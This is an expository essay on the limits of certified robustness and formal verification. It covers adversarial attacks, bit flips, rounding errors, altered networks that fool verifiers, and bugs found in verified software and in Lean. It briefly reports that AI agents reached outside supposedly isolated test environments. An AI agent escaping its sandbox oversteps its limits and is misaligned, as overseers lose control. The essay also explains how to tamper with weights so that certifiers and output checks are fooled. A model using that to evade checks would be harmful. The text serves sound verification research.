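Natural disturbances don't depend on what anyone has proved. If strong gusts have hit an airfield on three days a year for thirty years, its engineers can plan for about three such days next year, as long as the climate and the site haven't changed much.

Past frequency is a much worse guide to attacks than to accidental failures. Suppose a certain reflection on a camera lens makes a classifier fail and appears in one image in 10,000. In a million ordinary images, the operator should expect about 100 failures. If an analyst then publishes the reflection as a defeating condition, anyone who can shine a light at the camera can produce it in every image. The list of defeating conditions is as correct as before, but the estimate of 100 failures is no longer useful.

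*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) measured how much an attacker can gain from the certificates. Its attack, which used them to guide the search, produced the smallest adversarial perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median perturbation was more than 10% smaller.

Gilmer and colleagues describe the problem in terms of who moves first. If the attacker must choose a method before the defender builds the model, the method produces a fixed range of inputs, and the defender can train on examples of them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can adapt the method to the finished model, and the old examples may no longer resemble the new attacks. Researchers proposed several detectors that recognised adversarial images by their statistics, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many of them with attacks designed to evade them. The detectors might still have been useful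 against attackers who couldn't adapt, but their inventors often hadn't specified which kind of attacker they had in mind.

People can also react to a system in ways that make past data misleading, even if they mean no harm and aren't looking for a weakness. Freiesleben and Grote observe that an epidemiologist who predicts the spread of a virus has little reason to worry about adversarial attacks but good reason to worry about the effects of the prediction. For instance, a forecast of a severe outbreak may persuade people to stay at home, making the outbreak milder than forecast.

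Samples of a natural disturbance remain useful while the conditions that produced them last, but a collection of old attacks is useful mainly for checking that old weaknesses have not returned. To find new weaknesses, testers need the same information an attacker could get, including the proof, its assumptions and any certificates the system reveals. They also have to repeat the search when the defence changes or when someone publishes a new attack method, even if the system itself has stayed the same.

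### Text has no agreed small distance

Words can't change by small amounts the way a lag or a pixel's brightness can. The usual measures of distance between texts count the letters or words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, and these counts have little to do with meaning. Inserting "not" into "The patient is allergic to penicillin" adds one word and reverses the meaning. Rewriting the original as "Penicillin gives this patient a rash" changes almost every word but keeps nearly the same meaning.

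A certificate for text can't cover every small edit, because inserting one word can change the correct answer. Suppose a classifier decides whether a medical note reports an allergy. It should answer yes to "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and no to "The patient is not allergic to penicillin". If it gets both right, its answer changes after one insertion, so no sound verifier can certify the first answer against every one-word insertion. If a sound verifier does certify that "yes", the classifier must be wrong about the second sentence.

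Researchers can define the allowed changes to a text by listing the word replacements they consider harmless. For a 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word, the list allows about 3.7 quadrillion versions. A verifier may be able to cover all of them without trying each one, but the proof assumes that every replacement preserves the meaning of that sentence. "Chilly" can replace "cold" in a report about the weather but not in one about a patient's symptoms.

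Another option is to measure distance between the lists of numbers a language model produces from sentences, as in the benchmark with 30 numbers per sentence. This makes small changes possible again, but some points may not correspond to any sentence, so a wrong answer somewhere in the box doesn't prove that anyone could type a sentence that causes it.

A perturbation set for text is more convincing when it describes changes people really make. Gilmer and colleagues single out a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to cope with deliberately misspelt words because spammers were already using them to get past filters. Anyone could check against real spam whether the set included the misspellings that spammers used. The filter still made mistakes, and spammers could still try something else.

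A tester can study natural variation in text by sampling real typing errors, dialects and transcription mistakes from the people who will use the system. Testers simulating attacks should be free to rewrite the text as they like. Someone then has to read each apparent failure and decide whether the rewrite kept the original meaning, because if it didn't, the changed answer may be correct. This makes the search slow and expensive, and two readers may disagree about whether the meaning changed.

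### Attackers can change something other than the input

The certificates discussed so far cover changes to the input of a fixed network, but an attacker may find it easier to change the network. The toy network's score for class A uses a weight of 2, which a computer would normally store as 32 bits. Flipping one of these bits turns the 2 into 0, and flipping another turns it into −2. Either change makes the network answer B instead of A at the point (0.5, 0.4). Flipping any of the other 30 makes the weight larger and does not change the answer. A memory fault that flips one bit of this weight at random therefore has a 1 in 16 chance of changing the answer, while an attacker who can write to the memory can choose one of the two harmful bits. The certified radius of 0.27 applies only to the network with a weight of 2, so it covers neither case.

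A certificate doesn't rule out a backdoor from altered training data either, because the verifier examines only the finished network.

Changing the surroundings often requires no technical skill. Many papers on adversarial perturbations use the example of a stop sign with small marks that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which is easier and works in any light. Wind also knocks signs over, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, and making the classifier more robust to small marks does not help with that.

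They found the same pattern in other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid a speeding fine can hide the number plate under a retractable cover or fake mud. Someone who wants to get past both a face recognition system and a guard would do better with a realistic mask than with patterned glasses that fool only the computer.

Ordinary records are the best starting point for accidents of this kind. A memory manufacturer can measure how often bits flip, and a highway authority can count fallen signs. Testers simulating attacks need a goal instead of a perturbation set. If the goal is to make a self-driving car go through a junction without stopping, they can choose whether to alter the image, the software or the sign.

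## From the verified model to the program that runs

A certificate can be wrong about a deployed classifier even if nobody has tampered with the image, the weights or the surroundings. The proof is about a function of real numbers, whereas a computer keeps a limited number of digits, rounds after almost every operation, and adds long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware. This difference is the core of the implementation gap. It is tiny for most networks on most inputs, but the usual proofs rely on this without establishing it.

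### Why the order of a sum matters

Single precision, a common 32-bit number format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only the even ones. A program that works from left to right in single precision therefore gets

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives the correct answer, 1. It has the same problem at 2⁵³.

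The order of the additions matters too, so two programs that compute the same function in exact arithmetic can return different results. For example, a program that adds 2²⁴, 1 and 1 in single precision gets the exact sum, 16,777,218, if it adds the two ones first. If it starts with the large number, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 16,777,216.

Neural networks consist largely of such sums, since each neuron multiplies many numbers by weights and adds the products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among its cores and then combines the parts. The way it splits and combines them can depend on the chip, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs the GPU processes together. The effect is usually small. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) ran the same networks on four types of GPU, and the results of individual operations typically differed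 by a millionth to a hundred-thousandth.

### Sound for the model, unsound for the program

Szász and colleagues describe a deployed network by the set of all outputs it could produce for each input, because the order of its sums may change from run to run. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it is sound for the exact network, and practically sound if it is sound for every output that the deployed program could produce. Many verifiers already round their own calculations outwards, but this only makes them theoretically sound. Even a verifier that calculated with perfect precision would be verifying the exact network rather than the deployed program.

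The proofs use nothing more complicated than addition. For example, if interval analysis computes 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 by adding the ones first, it never has to round, so it returns the single value 16,777,218. A program that starts with 2²⁴ outputs 16,777,216, which is outside that interval. If the analysis also starts with 2²⁴, it rounds its bounds outwards twice and returns the range from 16,777,216 to 16,777,220, which contains both results.

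Szász and colleagues prove that, on any hardware that allows every order of addition, there is some sum and some order for the analysis such that the interval misses a possible result. The analysis is safe if it follows the order that produces the most extreme result, but simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find that order. The researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Verifiers that keep formulas instead of ranges have the same weakness, because their methods reduce to interval analysis when they add known numbers.

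To test real verifiers, the researchers built versions of a handwritten-digit classifier that behave normally in some numerical environments and wrongly in others. One version got 98.11% of test images right in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another responded to the order of addition, and its accuracy depended on the library, the processor and the batch size:

| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
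|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

The researchers then gave the altered networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 test images each. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of the images. All ten configurations passed this test on the network in the table. Six failed on a second network that responded to the order of addition. All ten failed on a third, and on a network that responded to precision. No theorem guaranteed the four successes on the second network, and Szász and colleagues attribute them to luck.

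The result for the third order-dependent network is less alarming than it sounds because the wrong behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments tested. The verifiers failed only in the sense that some possible order would trigger it. Requiring a verifier to cover every order is reasonable when nobody can list the orders that the hardware uses, but too strict when the order is known. The precision result is harder to dismiss because both formats are in everyday use.

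Someone who downloads a network from a stranger has good reason to worry about these attacks, but the attacks are much weaker evidence about networks that nobody designed to mislead a verifier.

### Ordinary networks and altered ones

Murray tested ordinary networks with the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which does its own calculations in exact arithmetic. A Lipschitz certifier overestimates how fast the margin can fall, so there was some hope that the overestimate would be large enough to cover the deployed network's rounding errors.

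A certificate proved for the model doesn't always hold for the program that runs. Murray searched for images very close to a boundary between classes and quickly found 30 false certificates for each of three classifiers running in single precision. Their radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. No one needs a guarantee against changes that small, but these cases prove that the certifier is not sound for the deployed program.

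He then asked whether any certified test image has a false certificate at the radius normally used for that dataset, which is what a user would want to know. An attack that looked for counterexamples among ordinary 8-bit images found none for any of the three classifiers. Such a search can miss counterexamples, but the result is credible here because the rounding errors in these networks are very small and most of the images passed the certifier's check by a wide margin.

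Finally, Murray played an adversary who controls the weights. He altered the three networks in a way that made almost no difference in exact arithmetic but made their rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit classifier still got 98.33% of test images right, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. This time the same kind of search found false certificates:

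| Images | Radius | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, since the search was incomplete. A user could not have told from the accuracy or the number of certificates that something was wrong. The ordinary networks were safe because their rounding errors happened to be small, but the certifier had never checked those errors.

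### A separate allowance for rounding

Using a larger Lipschitz constant would not repair the certifier. Two inputs can be as close together as the number format allows and still round differently, so the output can jump by a fixed amount over almost no distance. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the exact network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. An input x gets a certificate for changes up to ε only if

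computed margin at x − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ bounds how much rounding can change the margin at x, and E₂ bounds how much it can change the margin at any input within ε of x. The proof uses E₁ to get from the computed margin at x to the exact margin there, L to get from that to the exact margin at another input, and E₂ to get from that to the margin the program would compute at that input. In the toy network, with a margin of 0.6 and a Lipschitz constant of 2.24, setting E₁ and E₂ to 0.01 each would reduce the certified radius from 0.268 to 0.259.

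Murray calculates the allowances layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by only so much, and it adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The limit on the new error is valid for any order of addition. For the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and 1, it allows an error of slightly more than 2 in either direction, which is enough to include the result that interval analysis missed. (The machine-checked version of the proof assumes one fixed order.)

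The new certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified nothing for the altered networks at the usual radii. But for ordinary networks, some images lose certificates they had under exact arithmetic.

Measurements can recover many of these. Before deployment, an engineer runs the network on the same image in both single and double precision and measures the difference between the results just before the last layer. Double precision also has rounding errors, but a proven limit on them is extremely small. Adding that limit to the measured difference gives an upper limit on the error of the single-precision run. This is usually much lower than the worst case calculated from the weights alone, so E₁ is smaller.

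The engineer can't measure E₂ this way, because it covers far too many inputs to run. But the double-precision run also shows how large the numbers inside the network are for this image, and the Lipschitz constants limit how much larger they can become within ε. Because smaller numbers produce smaller rounding errors, a theorem can use these limits to bound E₂ for all the images within ε.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each method certifies, whether or not the classifier's answer is correct:

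| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding allowance | Allowance tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (handwritten characters) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |

CIFAR-10 is affected most because its images consist of many numbers, which makes the rounding errors large compared with the small radius. A network with the same architecture lost only 1.2 percentage points on another set of handwritten characters, so the size of the network does not explain the larger loss on CIFAR-10.

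Murray also compared his certifier with GPUPoly, a verifier that adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis. On EMNIST-Balanced, GPUPoly verified 54.5% of images as robust and correctly classified when it ignored rounding in the network, but only 0.7% when it accounted for single-precision rounding. The corresponding figures for Murray's certifier were 71.3% and 70.1%. The comparison favoured GPUPoly because Murray gave it a smaller perturbation set and too small a rounding allowance.

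The inequality doesn't require the measurements to come from the machine that will run the classifier. They only help to establish facts about the exact network near that image, and E₂ then covers any machine that rounds each operation by the usual floating-point standard. That the deployed machine does so is a separate assumption. Murray ran his networks through a simple program on a laptop and checked that the program followed this standard. He avoided TensorFlow, a widely used library, because it replaces the very smallest numbers with zero. He has extended the theory to cover this replacement, but not yet to cover specialised GPU code that merges several operations into one.

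The method also stops working at low precision. In a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits, the allowance becomes so large that the certifier certifies nothing, even for ordinary networks.

### Four other remedies and what they cost

A more radical solution is to replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones. In fixed-point arithmetic, every number is a whole multiple of the same small step, so additions are exact and their order doesn't affect the result, unless a result exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Products still need rounding, but the error is limited. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification. The engineer has to convert the network, find a step that suits both its largest and its smallest numbers, and certify the converted version.

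Another option is to keep floating-point numbers but force the program to run its operations in the same order every time. A verifier that follows the same order, with the same precision and rounding, is then practically sound. Repeatability alone isn't enough, because a program that is reliably wrong would pass any check for it. In the first row of the accuracy table above, for example, the network got 0.11% right at both batch sizes.

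The time and work needed to keep additions in a fixed order depend on which machines must produce the same results. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, took only 0.3% longer to run with PyTorch's ordinary settings for repeatable results. But these settings don't make results match across different types of GPU. To do that, engineers would have to replace the manufacturers' finely tuned libraries with code that adds in the same order on every GPU.

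George and colleagues address another part of the gap with TorchLean. Normally, an engineer writes a network in PyTorch and exports it to a file, which a verifier converts into its own format. Each conversion can change the function slightly, for example by treating the edges of an image differently, so the certificate may not apply to the original network. In TorchLean, engineers define the network once, in the proof assistant Lean. They can then use the same definition with exact numbers for proofs, with ranges to compute bounds, or with a bit-level model of single-precision arithmetic to run the network.

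This precision takes much more computing time. One stage of training a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds (about 20 minutes) with TorchLean's model of single precision. On 30 robustness properties of digit classifiers, the bounds Lean checked were good enough to prove 6. An outside solver reported proving 13, but Lean had not checked those proofs. Even for the 6, the check ran on the computer's built-in floating-point arithmetic, which Lean can't reason about.

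TorchLean can also run networks on a GPU, but the proof does not cover the GPU code. Developers can test whether that code agrees with the definition, but they have not proved that it does, so the agreement remains an assumption. George and colleagues acknowledge this, and a large part of what TorchLean offers is a list of the places where tests are still necessary.

Yao and colleagues accept that a network's results will differ between machines, and they measure by how much. They designed TAO for people who pay a provider to run a network and want to check that the provider ran it. For each operation in a network, they compared the results from four types of GPU on 50 inputs, recorded the largest differences, and multiplied them by three to get a tolerance. If a second party reruns the network and finds a difference above the tolerance, a dispute procedure traces it to one operation, which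 a small committee can then repeat.

For language models such as Qwen3-8B, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the proven worst cases. This matters because a dishonest provider could hide deliberate changes inside a loose limit. On BERT-large, an older language model, attackers who stayed within the loosest limits, calculated for the worst possible rounding, forced the answer they wanted in up to 58.6% of attempts, depending on how unlikely that answer was initially. Within tighter calculated limits, which accept a small chance of being wrong, no attack on BERT-large succeeded, but up to 2.4% of those on Qwen3-8B did. No attack on any network succeeded within the measured tolerances. There were no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs.

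The tolerances are convincing evidence about those networks on those GPUs, but they are not proven limits. A new type of GPU or an unusual input could produce a larger difference, and no theorem like Murray's extends the 50 measurements to other inputs. The tolerances also show only that two runs agree closely, so a certificate that relied on them would still need a limit on how much small differences between runs could change the margin. It would also have to assume that the measured tolerances hold.

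The overhead is modest unless someone disputes a result. Catching a dishonest provider requires someone to rerun the whole network, and settling a dispute takes the challenger additional computation equal to about 0.4 to 1.2 runs.

### Language models

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A rounding difference that changes a single token can therefore change everything after it. *Stochastic CHAOS* illustrates this with a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient.

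 One run continues with "eggs", and another, with slightly different rounding, continues with "butter".

This is most surprising in greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, where the program always picks the token with the highest score. In exact arithmetic, the same prompt would always get the same answer, but in practice the two best tokens sometimes have nearly equal scores, and rounding decides between them. If that happens once in 10,000 tokens, a 500-token answer has about a 5% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 5,000-token answer has about a 39% chance. Models that write out long chains of reasoning are therefore more likely to be affected.

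*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The accuracy and length of the answers varied across these combinations with BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 8 significant bits, so that adding 1 to 256 gives 256. The paper recommends single precision for research that others need to reproduce, although this doubles the memory the weights take up.

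Results can also differ between runs on the same hardware. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same questions varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0. A test score, like a certificate, can therefore depend on the numerical environment, and one run may not show how the model will perform once deployed.

Researchers disagree about the main cause. Yao and colleagues emphasise that the cores of a GPU can finish in a different order each time. The company Thinking Machines Lab, in an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), argues that this rarely matters when a language model is answering prompts. The company attributes the problem mainly to batch size changing with the number of people using the service, which would also happen on other kinds of processor.

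If Thinking Machines Lab is right, the program would give the same result whenever the batch was the same, so engineers could make it repeatable by writing code whose order of addition doesn't depend on the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that such code exists and produces identical outputs, but argues against using it, on the ground that variation in a model's answers is valuable. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code-editing models, says using such code slows inference by about 34%. It also reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs without the code. Both figures need independent confirmation.

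Quantisation is a larger but more predictable change. To save memory, a provider stores each weight with fewer bits, often 8 or 4. Suppose the toy network's weights of 2 and −1 have to fit a 4-bit format with 16 evenly spaced values from −2 to 2. The 2 stays the same, but the −1 becomes −0.93. At (0.5, 0.4), the answer is still A, and the certified radius rises from 0.27 to 0.28. At (0.4, 0.82), however, quantisation changes the answer from B to A.

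The old certificate doesn't apply to the quantised network, but an analyst who has the new weights can calculate a new one. Murray notes that some verifiers can bound the difference between a network and its quantised version over a whole range of inputs, though they assume exact arithmetic for both. For language models, these methods face the same obstacles as other proofs, and Murray's rounding allowance does not yet cover the exponentials in the models' attention layers.

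Users of a commercial service often can't tell which weights it is running. Yao and colleagues mention that a provider could cut costs unnoticed, for example, by quantising the model without declaring it. They expect this to be fairly easy to detect, because quantisation typically changes intermediate results by far more than rounding could. Detecting it still requires access to those results and to the original weights, which providers of closed models don't normally publish.

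## Whether the list of defeating conditions is complete

A list of defeating conditions is complete relative to a model if it covers every way the robust property can fail in that model. A computer can sometimes generate such a list and prove it complete. It is much harder to show that a list covers every way the property can fail in the world, because some failures involve things the model leaves out. For example, rounding can invalidate a certificate whose proof leaves out rounding, and an analyst who adds it to the list may still have missed something else.

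### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, computed a list that is complete relative to a model. Their example is an experimental system that steers a plane along a taxiway. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a neural network called TaxiNet estimates from each photograph how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers the plane left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

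The researchers left the camera and the network out of the analysis and calculated what these two parts would have to do to keep the plane safe. They call this requirement the weakest assumption because it is the least demanding one that guarantees safety. A stronger assumption, such as that every estimate is correct, would also guarantee safety, but it would add many harmless mistakes to the list of defeating conditions.

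In its simplest version, the model divides the taxiway lengthwise into three strips and the plane's heading into left, straight and right. The researchers first checked that the plane stays safe when every estimate is correct. Their algorithm then takes five steps:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the plane, and add an error state that the combined model enters whenever the plane breaks a safety rule. Hide every event except the plane's true states and the network's estimates.
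2. Work backwards from the error state. If the model can get from some state to the error state before the network produces another estimate, count that state as an error too, because no estimate can prevent the failure.
3. Where the same visible events could leave the model in several different states, group those states. If one of them is an error, count the whole group as an error.
4. Add a state for sequences of events that the model never produces, and place no restriction on the estimates that follow such a sequence.
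5. Delete the error state and every step that leads to it. The remaining sequences make up the weakest assumption.

Suppose the plane is in the right-hand strip and heading right, so that only a left turn keeps it safe. The controller turns left if the network's estimate is the right-hand strip with a heading of right or straight, or the middle strip with a heading of right. Two of these three estimates are wrong, one about the heading and one about the strip, but neither causes harm. Any of the other six possible estimates makes the plane leave the taxiway or turn too far.

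Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a camera and network keep the modeled plane safe if and only if they satisfy this assumption. The list therefore includes every perception error that could endanger the modeled plane and no harmless ones. Calculating a version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates took less than a tenth of a second with three strips and 82 seconds with 101 strips, when the model had 92,709 states.

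To complete the guarantee, someone would have to prove that the real camera and network satisfy the assumption. The researchers consider this infeasible. The proof would have to cover TaxiNet's 24 layers, and it would need a mathematical model of the camera and of everything that can change a photograph, such as the light. Faster verifiers would help with the layers but would still need a description of the photographs the camera might take.

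The researchers instead ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded its mistakes. When the plane was in the right-hand strip, one version of the network placed it in the middle strip 40% of the time. If errors in position and heading are independent, as their probabilistic model assumes, a plane that is in the right-hand strip and heading right gets an unsafe estimate about 26% of the time. The analysis had identified exactly which estimates were unsafe, but the researchers needed the images to find out that they were common.

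Step 4 also limits what the theorem covers, because in the model the plane moves only as the controller commands. Suppose the real plane is in the middle strip and heading straight when a crosswind pushes it into the right-hand strip. The model never produces that sequence, so the assumption places no restriction on the next estimate. If the network then reports the left-hand strip, the controller turns right and the plane leaves the taxiway, although the camera and network have satisfied the weakest assumption throughout. The theorem is still true because it covers only a plane that wind never moves. If someone thinks of wind and adds it to the model, the algorithm can calculate a new assumption that covers it.

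### What testers found in verified software

Programmers have also proved that ordinary software meets a specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Testers have since looked for failures in some of these programs, and their results show where lists of assumptions tend to be wrong or incomplete.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each coordinates several servers so that they can keep working with the same data. The researchers found 16 bugs:

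| Location | Bugs | One of the false assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk (the shim layer) | 11 | One read from the network returns a client's whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the first message from the checking program mentions no errors, the proof has succeeded |
| Specifications and tests | 2 | The specification forbids executing the same request twice |

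Some of the false assumptions were on the developers' lists. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, and its developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as they modeled it. But Chapar's servers sent updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages, and one lost message could permanently hide an update from some users. In Verdi, however, a server crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function generated from verified code ran out of memory. The proof did not consider memory, so it had no assumption about memory to check.

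A bug in IronFleet's tools could have invalidated everything those tools checked. If the prover crashed, the build tool reported success for any program, even one containing a false assertion. The prover supplied with IronFleet did crash, because someone had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable its protection against duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers agreed that the specification did not require this protection, but they did not consider the omission a bug because they understood the intended property differently. People who use a program can therefore find gaps in a list of defeating conditions that its writers consider complete.

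Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of this type. That study, by Yang and colleagues in 2011, tested 11 compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions, on randomly generated programs. It found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a verified compiler. Six of the CompCert bugs made it mistranslate programs and were in a part that its developers had not verified. Two others arose because the proof's model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. These two did no harm, because the next program in the chain rejected the oversized numbers. Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in a later version after about six processor-years of random testing.

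*What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually clear list of the assumptions behind the proofs for seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system). The proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state. They also assume that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory through direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor. According to a message on the seL4 mailing list, the kernel cannot generally enforce this, so each user has to check it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had reached outside systems from test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

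The seL4 developers call their list exhaustive but acknowledge its weak points. They have proved that the kernel meets certain conditions on its use of virtual memory, but not that these are all the conditions it needs, and they write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". They also know that one assumption is false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can escape, but the model leaves out timing, so an attacker may be able to learn something from how long an operation takes.

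### Two failures in Lean in 2026

The seL4 developers mention separately that they trust their prover, Isabelle, to check the proof correctly, and consider a failure very unlikely. In 2026, users of Lean, the proof assistant behind TorchLean, found serious bugs in two parts of it that they normally trust.

The kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how one defeating condition was discovered. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a file compression program. One of its main theorems guarantees that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing the result returns the original. The blogger removed the proofs to hide that the code was verified, then had an AI agent look for weaknesses by running the program about 106 million times on altered files.

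The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that reads ZIP file headers. This code didn't check the size given in the header, so when a 156-byte file listed its contents as several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the program reserved only 23 bytes and could then write past the end of them. Lean (2026) released a fix in April.

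The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but it is stronger evidence for Lean's protection against memory errors than for the compression theorem. Lean provides much of that protection without any special proof. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker can build a malicious file from scratch.

The second bug was in Lean's kernel, the small part that checks proofs. According to Openwall (2026), a site that publishes security reports, someone posted on 25 July a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both the kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. Lean's developers released a fix three days later and explained that nanoda did not have the kernel's bug but had a different one, and that one proof could exploit both.

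The kernel bug is weak evidence against ordinary Lean proofs, because exploiting it took a deliberately malicious program. It matters more to anyone who accepts proofs from strangers or from an AI system under pressure to produce them. A second checker still helps, but the two checkers in this case accepted the same false proof even though their bugs were unrelated.

### How well the proved parts held up

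Defenders of verification can point out that nearly all these failures were outside the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on their study, looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols that coordinate the servers, and found none. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 such mistakes, but the researchers warn against comparing the counts directly because those systems were widely used and had many more features. Still, they argue persuasively that a verified component can violate its proved property only if a programming mistake coincides with a mistake in the specification or the verifier that hides it.

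Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, makes a similar case from experience with cryptographic software. The HACL\* library contains about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Over nine years, users found bugs mostly in the connecting code. The developers also found two mistakes in the specifications. Bhargavan concludes that proofs let reviewers concentrate on a much smaller part of a program, and that testing is as essential for verified libraries as for unverified ones.

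He was responding to criticism of a newer library, libcrux, and wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software, the firm that published the criticism, disputes this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). In *Verification Theatre*, a preprint from the same firm, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four, which included a wrong constant, were in specifications and proofs.

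This disagreement is partly about words, because a program can match a wrong specification perfectly. Bhargavan's own account of HACL\* includes mistakes in specifications, so both sides accept that such mistakes happen. The number in libcrux is less certain, because the count comes from one party to a bitter dispute. Kobeissi (2026) also argues in *Verification Facade* that the tool that translates libcrux's code for verification can change the code's meaning, in which case the proof would be about a different program.

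The defenders are right that proofs removed many of the bugs they were meant to remove. This doesn't make the lists of assumptions complete, but it narrows the search for what they omit. In the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the components with the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, which a tester can read and try to break. For TaxiNet, the tester would have to examine the camera and whatever is in front of it, which no one can read through like code.

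### How engineers look for missing conditions

Safety engineers use structured methods to think of failures before they happen. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a design one part at a time and combines each flow or signal with guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse". For the taxiing plane, "more movement" might lead someone to think of a crosswind, and "late estimate" might lead them to ask what happens if the plane moves twice before the network has processed one photograph. The model includes neither possibility. In failure modes and effects analysis, the team asks how each component could fail, for example if dirt covered the camera lens, and what would follow.

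Reviewers can also challenge a system's safety case, which is the engineers' structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt that argument. Suppose a safety case claims that TaxiNet's estimates keep the plane safe and cites tests on thousands of images. One reviewer might produce a recording of the plane leaving the taxiway, which contradicts the claim. Another might show that some images are labeled with the wrong positions, so the evidence is unreliable. A third might accept the test results but point out that every image comes from a dry day. For each defeater, the engineers then have to answer it, change the system, or narrow the claim, for instance to dry weather.

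A defeater, unlike a defeating condition, is a doubt that may turn out to be unfounded. Writing defeaters down is still useful because the engineers then have to explain why they reject each one. It cannot guarantee completeness, because some defeaters may not occur to anyone.

Fonseca and colleagues automated part of the search for gaps in specifications. Their tool disables random pieces of a verified program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If the proof succeeds, the specification does not require what the tool removed. The tool disabled IronFleet's protection against duplicate requests without breaking the proof, after an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third. But the tool can remove only what programmers have put in, so it could not have exposed this gap if they had never thought of duplicate requests.

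Nobody has a complete list of defeating conditions for a real system, so it is hard to find out how many these methods miss. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Because they built the tools after finding the bugs, this is not a fair estimate of how many new bugs the tools would catch.

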